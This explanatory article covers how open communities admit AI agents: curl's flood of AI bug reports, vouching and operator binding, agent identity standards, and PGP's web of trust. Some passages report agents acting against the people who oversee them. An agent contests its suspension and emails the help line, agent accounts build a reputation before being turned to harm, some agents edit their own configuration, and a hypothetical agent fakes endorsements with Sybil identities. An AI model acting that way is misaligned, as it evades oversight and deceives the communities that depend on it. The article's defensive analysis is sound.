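# Web-of-trust admission of AI agents to shared digital commons

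## Why open communities are putting conditions on entry

A digital commons is a shared online resource that a community maintains and outsiders can add to. Examples include Wikipedia, open-source software projects, the preprint servers where scientists post papers before peer review, and the package registries from which programmers download ready-made components. Outsiders contributed much of their content, and joining usually took little more than an email address.

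Some newcomers are now AI agents, systems that act online by themselves, such as by opening accounts, editing pages or submitting code. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and that others can hold responsible for what it does. The community often cannot see who the operator is, and it may not know whether it is dealing with an agent at all. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among fifteen maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide what goes into it. One of them had suspected that a contributor was an agent, pressed the point, and learned that the contributor was a person.

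Communities have long used vouching to decide whether to admit strangers. A vouch is a member's recorded statement that the community should let a newcomer in. The member who makes it, called the voucher, can be a person or a program. If newcomers may later vouch for others, the vouches form a web of trust, a network in which trust in one member extends, within limits, to those the member vouches for. For example, if a maintainer knows the operator of a code-writing agent and vouches for the agent, a colleague who has never heard of the operator can accept the agent on the maintainer's word. How reliable the vouch is depends on what the maintainer checked and what the maintainer would lose by being wrong.

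### Admission, review and permissions

A vouch usually affects admission, the decision to let an account contribute at all. Review is a separate control, in which someone examines a single contribution and accepts or rejects it. Permissions, a third control, determine what a member may do without asking anyone, such as changing the code directly or publishing a new release.

Admission, review and permission are distinct on GitHub, the code-hosting platform. Admission means an outsider can open a pull request to propose a change. Review means a maintainer reads the change and decides whether to merge it. Permission means the project has authorised a collaborator to alter the code directly.

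A project can be lax about one of these and strict about another. curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks, lets outsiders open pull requests, but nobody on the team spends time on a request until it has passed some 200 automated test jobs, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects in the AI era* (Chiang, 2026). Open admission takes little of the team's time there because the first round of review is automated. curl got into trouble with reports of security flaws, which have no comparable test. A person has to read each one and work out whether it is true.

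### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

Proposing a change to a project used to take enough effort that most contributors had engaged with the project first. That effort served as an unwritten entry rule, though GitHub's *Welcome to the eternal september of open source* acknowledges that it also kept people out. Generative AI has removed much of the effort of creating a contribution, but according to GitHub, the effort of reviewing one has not dropped.

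curl has the best-documented case. From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, gave the figures when he announced its end in January 2026. The programme had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over 100,000 US dollars. In earlier years somewhat more than 15% of submissions turned out to be real vulnerabilities. From 2025 the rate fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist, along with a decline in the human ones, and the bounty stopped on 31 January.

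In an earlier post, *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that each report occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. Some of the team had perhaps three hours a week for curl. If one report in twenty is genuine, the team spends 30 to 240 person-hours for every real vulnerability. At the older rate of 15%, the same effort per report gives 10 to 80.

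Punishing offenders did not help much either. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a submission, but a new user could open another account. Penalties are weak when identities are easy to replace, which is a large part of the case for setting conditions on entry.

curl was not typical. HackerOne's figures showed that other open-source bounty programmes, among them those of Ruby, Node and Rails, had flat or slightly falling volumes over the same year. Nor do the 2025 figures still hold for curl itself. By April 2026 the confirmed share was back at 15 to 16%, as Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), with reports arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In October Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote that the invented reports were "practically gone", and that every one of the hundreds received in recent months had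 involved AI to some extent. It is tempting to credit the end of the bounty. Stenberg mainly credits better tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, an article in the Swedish electronics press.

The workload did not fall when the reports improved. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of October 24, 2026, about ten arrived every day during one stretch of October. A good report can also take longer to handle than a bad one, since somebody has to establish whether a real fault is also a security risk. In slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) put the work at hours to days per issue. The slides also cite an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost 315 dollars in fees and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting them at half an hour each would cost 128,000 dollars in engineers' time. The half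 hour is an assumption and the company sells security products, but even if the estimate were ten times too high, sorting the findings would cost about 40 times as much as producing them.

In response, the curl team has asked reporters since 26 October to file flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below the "high" level, as Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). To slow the rate of code contributions, the team also limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, with or without AI.

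### Useful work from machines

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a community that banned AI agents would lose useful contributions. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library he maintains, involve AI in some capacity. The early AI-made fixes he found in other people's copies of the code were not worth merging because they patched symptoms. Over the past year, he writes, such fixes have begun to land in roughly the right place, and users who once sent complaints now send detailed patches.

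This is one maintainer's estimate for one library, and "involves AI" covers everything from an agent working alone to a programmer who asked a chatbot for help. De Icaza also qualifies the claim that checking still takes a lot of work. Before reading a patch line by line, he runs two AI reviewers over it, and they catch problems that would take him hours to trace. He pays for the tools himself and concedes that a few overstretched maintainers would find this review hard to scale.

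curl supplies a count. In late October 2026 one of its maintainers enrolled the project in OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic's AI looks for security flaws in open-source code. As Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, recounts, the first delivery was a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team Stenberg leads confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one had the matter backwards: its proposed patch would have created the weakness it warned of. So 41 of the 45 findings, or 91%, pointed to something real, though only 11% were what the email had called them. The project had invited this scan and knew who was running it, which is more than most maintainers know about what reaches them.

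### What a filter saves and what it loses

Suppose a community without an entry rule receives 100 submissions, of which 5 are useful, and each takes an hour to check. The community spends 100 hours checking, or 20 hours for each useful contribution.

Suppose a filter lets through 80% of the useful submissions and 10% of the rest. On average, it would reject one of the five useful submissions and pass the other four, along with 9.5 of the remaining 95. Checking those that pass would take 13.5 hours, or about 3.4 hours per useful contribution.

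In general, if a share *p* of submissions is useful, the filter passes a fraction *t* of the useful and *f* of the rest, and checking takes *h* hours, then each useful contribution costs

*h* × (1 + (*f*/*t*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*)

hours to find. Without a filter, *f* and *t* both equal 1 and the expression shrinks to *h*/*p*. The saving therefore depends heavily on how bad the incoming work is. The same filter gives these results at three levels of quality:

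| Useful among 100 submissions | Hours per useful one, no filter | Hours per useful one, with filter | Useful ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 15 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 18 |

The top row resembles curl's bounty in 2025, where the filter is well worth using. The bottom row is closer to the OSS-Scanner delivery, if ordinary bugs count as useful. In that row the filter saves 27 hours of checking, but mostly by turning away good work. A community that has more sound contributions than it can handle needs more reviewers or a limit on quantity, such as curl's cap of two.

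The 80%, the 10% and the hour are all invented. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend deciding whom to vouch for. Under a vouching rule, the fifth of useful contributions that is lost will tend to come from people who know nobody inside the community, rather than from contributors at random.

### Open, banned or gated

Entry rules range from open, where anyone may contribute and projects rely on review alone to screen contributions, to an outright ban. Gated rules fall between the two and admit newcomers who meet a condition, such as a vouch, a deposit or a trial period. GitHub's new limits on who may open pull requests let projects build such gates. Outright bans are a minority among large projects. Chiang cites a tracker, Open Source Says No, that listed AI policies at 221 prominent projects on 20 November 2026, of which 24 ban AI-generated contributions. Most of the others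 accept AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review, which regulate how people contribute but don't restrict who may do so.

Some communities have reasons for a ban beyond the work of checking contributions. Members of Codeberg, a non-profit code host in Germany, voted 358 to 144 in July 2026 to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, those built mostly by prompting a language model. Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026), in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, complain that projects with one developer and almost no users consume as much computing as some of the largest community efforts, and argue that language models endanger free software as a whole. SourceHut, a smaller host, followed in August. DeVault (2026), in *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs*, also mentions outages and wasted resources but calls the decision mainly a matter of politics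 and ethics, an objection that even a perfectly accurate filter would not resolve.

Libera.Chat, a volunteer-run chat network for free-software projects, bans agents for what they are able to do. According to Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), people kept connecting agents built with the OpenClaw and Hermes software although the network's policies already prohibited this. Staff assume that a language model may at any moment take any action its software allows. Bots may not join a channel without permission from the people who run it, and staff may ban software that is prone to breaking these rules through misconfiguration. Attendees at the meeting reaffirmed that these rules together exclude any agent that could in theory "wander" from channel to channel, even if it has never done so. Several operators had written in suggesting that the policy did not cover their software.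 Attendees still declined to name products because they believed that agents and operators would treat anything missing from a list of examples as exempt.

The reason given in Libera.Chat's *Frequently Asked Questions* is that staff cannot be confident in a model that can alter its own configuration. Ordinary bots remain welcome under a separate policy. The network has since added a marker that a bot can set on itself and a channel setting that keeps out marked bots unless they are invited, as described in *New And Upcoming Features*, a post signed "She". The marker does not identify the bot's operator, and a dishonest operator can leave it off.

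Bans generally have that weakness. De Icaza offered the game engine Godot a small fix that his team had already tested in production, and disclosed that he had used AI. The project rejected it. He argues that such rules punish honest contributors, encourage others to hide their use of AI, and leave good fixes in private copies of the code. Refusing an agent can also take work. jaz (2026), who helps run the Welsh social media server toot.wales, reported that an agent had tried to open an account, appealed its suspension by disputing the wording of the policy, and then emailed the help line.

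### Too much work and the wrong newcomer

Almost everything so far concerns the volume problem, in which more work arrives than people can check. Much of that work may be poor, although curl's experience since the spring shows that good work can also arrive in quantities too large to check. The trust problem is a separate one, in which a capable newcomer submits sound work but means harm.

Chiang argues that tighter entry rules address the volume problem but not the trust problem, because serious attacks on software tend to come through accounts that a project already trusts, as with the 2024 backdoor in the xz compression tool. Wasser relays second-hand stories of agent accounts that build a reputation through valid contributions before their operators put them to harmful use. Wasser directly saw a cruder case, in which an account that was clearly an agent posted empty review comments and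 dozens of pull requests within hours, and banned it. The account was trying to gain standing that normally takes weeks or months to earn, but a more patient operator could have set a slower pace.

The filter from the earlier example does not stop such an operator, because it passes 80% of useful submissions and the operator's early submissions are useful. An operator who fails once can open a second account for free, and the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is 96%. Creating many identities that look independent but have one controller is called a Sybil attack, and it works against any entry rule that evaluates each account separately.

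A filter meant to limit volume also does more harm when it wrongly admits an attacker than when it wrongly admits a poor contributor. The poor contributor wastes an hour of a reviewer's time, but the attacker may harm everyone who installs the software. An attacker who has only been admitted still has to get each change past a maintainer. The danger grows if, after months of good conduct, the project lets the account merge changes or publish releases on its own.

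## What a vouch for an agent can attest to

A maintainer who vouches for a colleague vouches for one person with one history. The colleague may turn out badly, but cannot work as two people at once or sell their reputation to a stranger. An agent has no body to identify it, so the maintainer has to decide whether the vouch covers the account, the cryptographic key, the model, the model together with its instructions and tools, or the operator.

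### What a voucher can check

The account is the easiest to check because its record is public. A voucher can read the account's contributions and see how reviewers responded, but can't tell from the record who or what produced those contributions. The operator could also connect a different agent to the account or sell the password the day after the vouch.

A cryptographic key gives firmer evidence. The holder signs messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. If the voucher sends a random message and gets it back correctly signed, the replier has the private key. (Signatures in PGP, an encryption system for email, also attest to who owns a key.) *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes a proof that an attacker cannot pass for a registered agent without forging its signature. The proof does not cover an attacker who registers a thousand new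 agents, each with its own valid key. The design relies on the cost of registering to deter that.

Several agents can also use one key. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national identity system in which an agent can start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and these can sign with their parent's key. Nobody can then tell their signatures apart, so an action can be traced only to the group. The operator could add another sub-agent after the vouch, and it could sign with the same key.

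A voucher who attests to the model, such as a particular version of Claude or GPT, can rely on published test results. But many operators use the same model, for good and bad ends, and an outsider can rarely confirm which model is answering. The operator can also replace the model overnight. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, report moving a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and also to a different machine and chat service. The agent's identity record, memory, code version and task numbers carried over, but they do not claim that it behaved the same afterwards.

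The model with its instructions and tools is closer to what most people mean by "the agent". Zhao and Zhao instead define the agent as its identity record, memory and code, including prompts and tools, and treat the model as a replaceable part. Their definition suits an owner who wants to keep an assistant through a model upgrade. It is less suitable for someone vouching for the agent, because a vouch is a prediction about behaviour and the model shapes behaviour.

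With the operator's cooperation, a voucher could read the agent's instructions, run it on test tasks and record a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes. However, the agent's memory is meant to grow, so a fingerprint that includes it soon stops matching. A matching fingerprint also doesn't prove that the running agent uses those files. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes measuring the agent instead, on five metrics that include continuity and consistency. Its definition of identity allows an agent's attributes to hold steady for a while and change later, so a good score needs a date. Repeated checks also take time. A project with 40 vouched agents, each updated weekly, would spend 20 hours a week on re-checking if each check took half an hour.

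A voucher can ask the usual questions about the operator: name, past conduct and how closely the operator supervises the agents. The operator could become careless the next day or hand the work to someone else, but vouching for anybody carries those risks.

### Copying, alteration, transfer and numbers

Agents differ from people in four ways that matter to a voucher. First, an operator can copy them. Zhao and Zhao point out that if someone copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies carry the same identifier. A vouch that names the identifier covers both, even though their memories diverge from then on. Their software lets only one copy act at a time. Each move to a new machine raises a counter, and cooperating systems refuse work from a copy with an old number. A malicious copy with its own working credentials can ignore the counter, so stopping it takes outside help, such as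 a service that revokes the credentials.

Operators can also alter an agent without telling anyone. A person's change of heart may be just as hard to see, but an operator can reverse an agent's purpose by editing one line of its instructions, without changing its account or key. The company that supplies the model may also change it without the operator noticing. Libera.Chat's staff noted that some agents can even edit their own configuration.

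Another difference is that an agent's record can pass intact to a new owner. ERC-8004, a registry standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, makes identities transferable by design. Someone who buys an agent with two years of sound contributions gets its standing without having earned it.

Finally, one operator can run many agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites Moltbook, a social network with more than 1.5 million agents, for which security researchers could find only about 17,000 human operators, or one for every 88 agents. Running many agents is not misconduct in itself, and the researchers may have missed some operators. But if each agent on such a network had one vote, the average operator could outvote dozens of people who each ran one agent.

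### Counting operators instead of agents

The main proposed fix is operator binding, which ties each agent to a responsible party in a way that others can check. An agent can name its operator, as TomWikiAssist did on Wikipedia, but it could give anyone's name. Binding therefore needs confirmation from the operator, such as a statement that identifies the agent's key and is signed with the operator's own key.

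In a framework written for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort deployments of agents by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may agree on rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment where nobody is in charge. A digital commons falls somewhere between the last two, because its maintainers can set rules for their own project but have no authority over the places the agents come from.

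The framework illustrates the problem with a hypothetical agent that fakes a reputation. The agent registers many identities, which vouch for one another and build up clean histories. Another agent checks the reputation system to see whether the first is safe to deal with. The first agent appears to be widely used and independently endorsed by many others, so the second goes ahead. Any genuine warning gets lost among the fake praise because the system treats the number of endorsing identities as a sign of trust.

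Reid and colleagues list three controls. Proof of personhood limits each human to one root credential, and the person's other credentials derive from it. Operator binding lets others see when several agents belong to the same party. Behavioural detection looks for clusters of fake identities in account data and activity, much as online shops look for fake reviews. The first two depend on each other, because binding each agent to an operator achieves little if one person can register as fifty operators.

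Suppose a newcomer arrives with twelve vouches from other agents, and the community requires three. Operator A runs the newcomer and eight of the vouching agents.

| Operator | Vouches counted by agent | Vouches counted by operator |
|---|---|---|
| A, who also runs the newcomer | 8 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 2 |

The newcomer is admitted under the first count but not under the second. Under the second, creating more agents doesn't help operator A, who would have to find or invent another operator. The rule also disadvantages honest operators with many agents, since a laboratory with thirty well-run agents gets the same single voice as a hobbyist with one.

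Some evidence suggests that the count matters. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of ERC-8004, found that fake identities were widely used to manipulate reputations on all three blockchains it covered. It recommends limiting influence per operator rather than per address. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes a protocol that applies the same idea to misconduct by keeping violations on the operator's record, so registering the agent again does not clear them. The protocol also penalises most agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three fields of activity. Its designers set the thresholds at small scale, and how well those thresholds hold up under attack is an open question.

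### The state of the standards

Binding between communities requires a common credential format and issuers they trust. Neither was settled at the start of December 2026, when *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) described a "land grab" among agent protocols, including identity protocols.

One of the more developed proposals is KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System), which the identity-verification company Vouched donated to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body for open identity standards. Keisner and Hobbs, in *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, compare it to a power of attorney. The agent presents its own identifier, a credential for the person it acts for, and a signed statement of what that person has authorised it to do. A service can check all three without having dealt with the agent before.

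KYA-OS has three levels of conformance. The lowest accepts existing login formats, the second requires services to verify the delegation with each request, and the highest adds permanent audit trails. A merchant has used related tools to let agents make purchases. For a code project, the delegation would settle only part of the question, since an operator's permission to submit patches does not oblige anyone to accept them. A version 1 specification exists, though Keisner and Hobbs call the donation a starting point. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced its current name in April, along with new working group members.

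The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, hosts a group with similar aims. According to its W3C page, *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group*, the group plans specifications covering levels of trust, revocation, and credentials that bind agents to the organisations controlling them. Aaron Adolfo Grego proposed the group on 22 April 2026, and in July the page still listed choosing a chair as the next step. W3C's hosting of the group does not imply endorsement.

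Other bodies are working on narrower parts of the problem. Flanagan's *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026) describes Web Bot Auth, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group developing cryptographic authentication for automated visitors to websites. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that participants at the IETF's San Francisco meeting were still discussing whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. In February, the US standards agency NIST invited views on how organisations might identify agents and which metadata are essential, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). By late October it had published the second post in a series on the subject, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

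China has moved faster. Its market regulator released national standards for connecting agents, with a unified identity system, on 26 June 2026, according to *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 13 Ethereum standards proposals aimed directly at AI agents, two of which had reached final status.

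Reid and colleagues consider the technical components mature but find that a widely trusted issuer is missing. They compare the situation with that of web certificates, where Let's Encrypt made encrypted connections near-universal by running a free, automated certificate service. Nobody runs an equivalent service for agents. Revocation is also difficult, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Current systems make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

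### What personhood credentials would add

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues for tools that let people show they are real online while protecting their privacy. In an admission system, a credential that each person can obtain only once would limit how many operators one person could pose as, however many agents that person runs.

A proof-of-personhood credential attests to nothing about the agent itself. A person can hand it to a program, so it shows at most that somebody stands behind the account. Companies and foundations also run agents, and the credential suits them only if an employee is willing to answer for the agents personally. Commercial versions are arriving despite these limits. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World, which offers biometric proof of being human, launched tools for banks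 in October that include verification of AI agents.

### Privacy, hired names and competence

The privacy objection is that binding exposes the people behind agents. Flanagan worries about identifiers that let different services link one person's activities. An agent's instructions can reveal more than browsing does. Flanagan's example is a request for a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without the employer finding out. Binding would also particularly burden contributors who use pseudonyms, some of whom have good reason to.

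He and colleagues reply that a system can tie an agent to a verified party without disclosing who that party is. In their system, a person proves their identity once, to a service of China's Ministry of Public Security. The service sends a second agency, the State Information Center, a reference number without a name. The centre links the number to the keys of the person's agents and issues credentials confirming that a verified party stands behind each one. Only the ministry knows who the person is, and only the centre knows which agents are linked to the number, so a legal authority has to compel both to trace an agent.

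The protection depends on the two agencies staying separate. Both belong to the same state, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and nothing technical prevents the state from combining their records. A person whose identity is traced in legal proceedings receives no notice. Registration is voluntary under present law. The system was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026, and the July paper contains no results from its use.

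A community that counts vouches by operator needs to know whether two agents have the same operator, which is slightly more than a promise that some verified party exists. A pseudonym that stays the same within one community and differs in every other would be enough. The reference number already works this way between a person and the State Information Center. If code projects adopted the idea, they could count and ban operators without learning their names. The drawback is that one project could not warn another about an operator.

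An operator can also be a shell company or a person hired to lend their name. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified accounts, since every real-name registration system has produced one. A paid or coerced stand-in passes every check, so a trace that follows the system's rules leads to the wrong person. Verifying each person only once makes this easier, because the stand-in can keep linking new agents. Organisations pose a similar problem, since one owner may control several registered companies.

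Binding makes a false identity harder to create, but not impossible. An attacker who needs three apparently independent operators has to recruit three people or set up three companies, where three email addresses would once have been enough. That is a real obstacle to casual abuse but a small one for an attacker with a valuable target. Behavioural detection is therefore still needed, and it can pick out operators whose agents always vouch for one another.

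Even a genuine operator may be incompetent. Reyzelman (2026) objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that an identity layer shows who is requesting access but leaves open whether to grant it. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) gives a reason to take this objection seriously for code. It compares the documentation of four coding agents with the terms of service of seven providers. The terms make users responsible for checking what the agents produce, but the documentation describes no record that would show a user had done so. The terms for Cursor, a coding tool, make the user responsible for evaluating suggestions, while the documentation describes the product evaluating them and recording an approval.

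Supporters of binding can concede the point, because binding establishes who is responsible for an agent and leaves the quality of its work to review. He et al. argue that monitoring, reputation and preventive limits all have value, but that someone harmed by an agent has a legal remedy only if the action can be traced to a specific party. Few volunteer projects are likely to sue over a bad patch, so it is more useful to them that they can refuse all of an operator's agents at once, including any created later. A voucher can help by stating what they checked, since having watched the operator read and correct an agent's patches before sending them is stronger evidence than having met the operator.

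## Chains of signatures: the PGP web of trust

The best-known web of trust developed around PGP, the email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Anyone who wants to send an encrypted message needs the recipient's public key, but an impostor can publish a key under somebody else's name. Web browsers address this problem by relying on companies that certify websites' keys. In the 1992 manual for PGP 2.0, Zimmermann proposed doing without such authorities. Each user would choose "trusted introducers" among the people they knew, collect signatures on their own key and share them. Zimmermann expected this to produce "a decentralized fault-tolerant web of confidence for all public keys".

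*PGP User's Guide, Volume I* (Zimmermann, 1994) billed the program as "Public Key Encryption for the Masses", but few keys were widely signed. According to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*, only about a third of keys in January 1996 had a signature from any other key, and a sixth had two or more.

Users tried to close the gap with key-signing parties, often held at conferences. Participants show one another identity documents and compare fingerprints, the short codes that identify their keys. Each person then signs the keys they have checked and uploads the signatures to a keyserver, a public directory of keys.

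Debian, a volunteer-built version of Linux, began using these signatures to admit new developers. *Are you strongly connected?* (2003), an analysis of its developers' keys, described a chain of signatures from every key to every other as an ideal that was probably impossible in practice. In the Linux kernel project, a developer joins the web of trust once two other kernel developers have signed the developer's key, according to *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report from LF Decentralized Trust, the part of the Linux Foundation that works on digital identity.

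### Believing a key and trusting its owner

Someone who signs a PGP key asserts only that the link between the key and a user ID, usually a name and an email address, is authentic (David, 2023, *Pretty graphics for the Web of Trust*). PGP keeps a separate record of how far to rely on the signer's word.

Validity is the belief that a key belongs to the person named on it. Owner trust is confidence in that person as an introducer, someone who checks identities carefully before signing other people's keys. A user can be certain that a key belongs to a friend and also know that the friend signs keys without checking identities. The friend's key is then valid, but his signatures on other keys should count for nothing. Signatures are usually public, but Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011) note in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* that users set owner trust by hand and that it stays on their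 own computers.

GnuPG, a free program that follows the same standard as PGP, combines the two. By default it accepts a key as valid if one fully trusted introducer or three marginally trusted introducers have signed it, provided the chain of signatures from the user's own key is at most five steps long. Users can change these numbers. The calculation goes like this:

1. GnuPG starts from the user's own key.
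2. It marks as valid every key that the user has signed.
3. Among the valid keys, it picks out those whose owners the user has rated as introducers, and counts their signatures on other keys. One full or three marginal signatures make a key valid.
4. It repeats the third step with the newly valid keys, up to the limit of five steps.

Suppose Ana has met Ben, Carla, Dev and Ed and signed their keys. She trusts Ben fully as an introducer and the other three marginally. She has not rated anyone else.

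| Key | Signed by | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay's | Ben | One full | Valid |
| Gus's | Carla and Dev | Two marginal | Not valid |
| Gus's, a month later | Carla, Dev and Ed | Three marginal | Valid |
| Hana's | Fay | Nothing | Not valid |
| A fake key in Gus's name | 40 identities invented by Mallory | Nothing | Not valid |

Ana's software does not accept Hana's key as valid. It accepts that Fay's key belongs to Fay, but Ana has never said whether Fay is a careful introducer, so Fay's signature on Hana's key doesn't count. If Ana decides to trust Fay fully, Hana's key becomes valid at three steps: Ana to Ben, Ben to Fay, Fay to Hana. A key six steps away would be invalid even if Ana fully trusted everyone in between.

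Gus's first attempt would have succeeded in early versions of PGP, which by default required only two marginal introducers and limited chains to four steps. *The Web of Trust*, an older description of PGP, gives an example in which two marginally trusted friends together get a key accepted.

Mallory's forty identities are a Sybil attack, which fails because Ana would have to rate them as introducers by hand. Ulrich and colleagues considered large-scale attacks of this kind unlikely for that reason. But this protection takes effort, since Ana also has to rate every honest introducer by hand.

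The rule for marginal introducers works best if they err independently. If an impostor can fool each of them one time in ten, the chance of fooling all three is one in a thousand. But if Carla, Dev and Ed all looked at the same forged passport at the same party, the chance stays close to one in ten. Long chains add risk. A five-step chain passes through four introducers, and if each gets an identity right 95% of the time, all four are right only 81% of the time.

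### How much of the network people could use

A chain from Ana to Gus does not imply a chain back. Researchers therefore look for the largest strongly connected set, the largest group of keys in which every key leads to every other. This set had 3,100 keys in 1996. Ulrich and colleagues downloaded the keyservers' database as of December 2009 and found a much larger set, along with a great many keys outside it that were of little use to anyone.

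| Keys in December 2009 | Number |
|---|---|
| All keys on the servers | 2,725,504 |
| Current keys with a signature to or from another key | 325,410 |
| Largest strongly connected set | 44,952 |
| Outside the set, but reachable from it | about 92,000 |
| Outside the set, with a signature leading into it | about 18,000 |

The main set held 14% of the keys in the signature network and under 2% of all keys on the servers. Its members could also find chains to 92,000 keys outside it, whose owners could not find chains back. More than half of the 325,410 keys fell into none of the last three groups.

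Chains inside the main set were often too long for GnuPG, which accepts at most five steps. The average distance between two keys was 6.07 steps. Ulrich and colleagues conclude that about 40,000 of the 45,000 keys were reachable within the limit, but the most that any single key could reach was 40,100. Three quarters of the keys could reach at most 30,500 others, or about 68% of the set.

Even these figures are upper bounds, because they assume that each user trusts every introducer in the chain. Most keys in the main set had only one or two signatures. That was too few for three marginal introducers to validate the key, so it was valid only if the user fully trusted an introducer who had signed it.

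The German publisher Heise ran a service that signed strangers' keys in bulk, but only 2,578 of the 23,813 keys it signed were in the main set. Most of the other owners had presumably collected one signature and stopped there. The main set was hard to break up and did not depend on such services. When Ulrich and colleagues removed Heise's key and those of two similar organisations from their data, 42,455 keys remained connected. Removing the 240 best-connected keys still left about 40,000 connected. Most people who had published a key, however, never really joined the network.

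Leiding and Dähn (2016) observed that earlier methods of scoring chains ignored whether the email addresses on them still worked. A chain can look sound even though it runs through people who stopped using their keys years ago.

### Effort, exposure and the flood of 2019

The main set kept growing, from about 18,000 keys in early 2003 to 62,000 at the start of 2018, according to Henk Penning, who tracked it. By May 2019 it had shrunk to about 57,500.

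The system never spread further partly because it took effort to use. Newcomers had to meet existing members in person, which was difficult for those who lived far from any, and users had to understand the difference between validity and owner trust. Werner Koch, GnuPG's main author, had given up on the idea by 2017. A commenter on the Linux news site LWN (2019) recalled that Koch considered the web of trust inherently broken and thought that only some geeks could follow it.

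Koch also objected that the signatures together form a public record of who knows whom. Each one usually implies that two people met, and its date suggests when. A user could keep signatures private, but then nobody else could build a chain through them. Koch preferred "trust on first use", in which software stores the first key it encounters for a correspondent and warns the user if the key later changes.

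The keyservers let anybody attach a signature to anybody else's key, and they never deleted anything. In June 2019 an attacker exploited this by attaching tens of thousands of bogus signatures to the keys of Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, both well known in the OpenPGP community. GnuPG became very slow or failed when it tried to load those keys.

Ulrich and colleagues were right that invented signers could not make a false key valid. But such signers could still make a genuine key unusable by flooding it with signatures, which nobody could remove from the keyservers. In July 2019 GnuPG's developers changed the default so that the program discards other people's signatures when it fetches a key from a keyserver. This protected users from the flooding, but it also discarded the signatures from which the program builds its chains. People who still want GnuPG to calculate a key's validity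 from those chains have to get the signatures some other way.

Konstantin Ryabitsev, who works for the Linux Foundation, keeps the Linux kernel developers' keys in a dedicated repository. Strangers cannot flood a collection that one person curates, but the web of trust then depends on a central custodian, the arrangement Zimmermann had wanted to avoid.

### What a signature leaves out

Even if the calculation works perfectly and Ana is certain that a key belongs to Gus, she has learned nothing about whether he writes good code or intends to sabotage hers. A signature on his key certifies only that the key is his, so it can be correct even if he is malicious. Owner trust doesn't help, because it concerns how carefully Gus checks other people's identities.

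Ryabitsev's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* gives PGP a modest role. It helps protect the integrity of the kernel's code and, to a lesser degree, provides trusted communication between developers. A signature no longer matches if someone tampers with the signed release on its way to users, but it still matches if the developer who signed the release put the fault there.

Communities nevertheless use these signatures for admission, with some justification. Two kernel developers who sign a colleague's key may well have worked with that person for years, so their signatures are also a rough sign of good standing. But a signature doesn't record how well the signer knows the key's owner, and a developer who had only checked a stranger's passport would produce the same kind of signature. The signatures are an even weaker sign for an AI agent, because its operator can replace the model or its instructions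 and keep the signed key.

### ERC-8107 and the single path

*ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) adapts PGP's trust levels for AI agents. The proposal, which was still under review in autumn 2026, describes a public registry on the Ethereum blockchain where agents vouch for one another. The registry identifies agents by their Ethereum Name Service (ENS) names, such as alice.eth. A vouch is either "Marginal", meaning the agent is generally trustworthy, or "Full", meaning the voucher relies on the agent's judgement as much as on its own checks.

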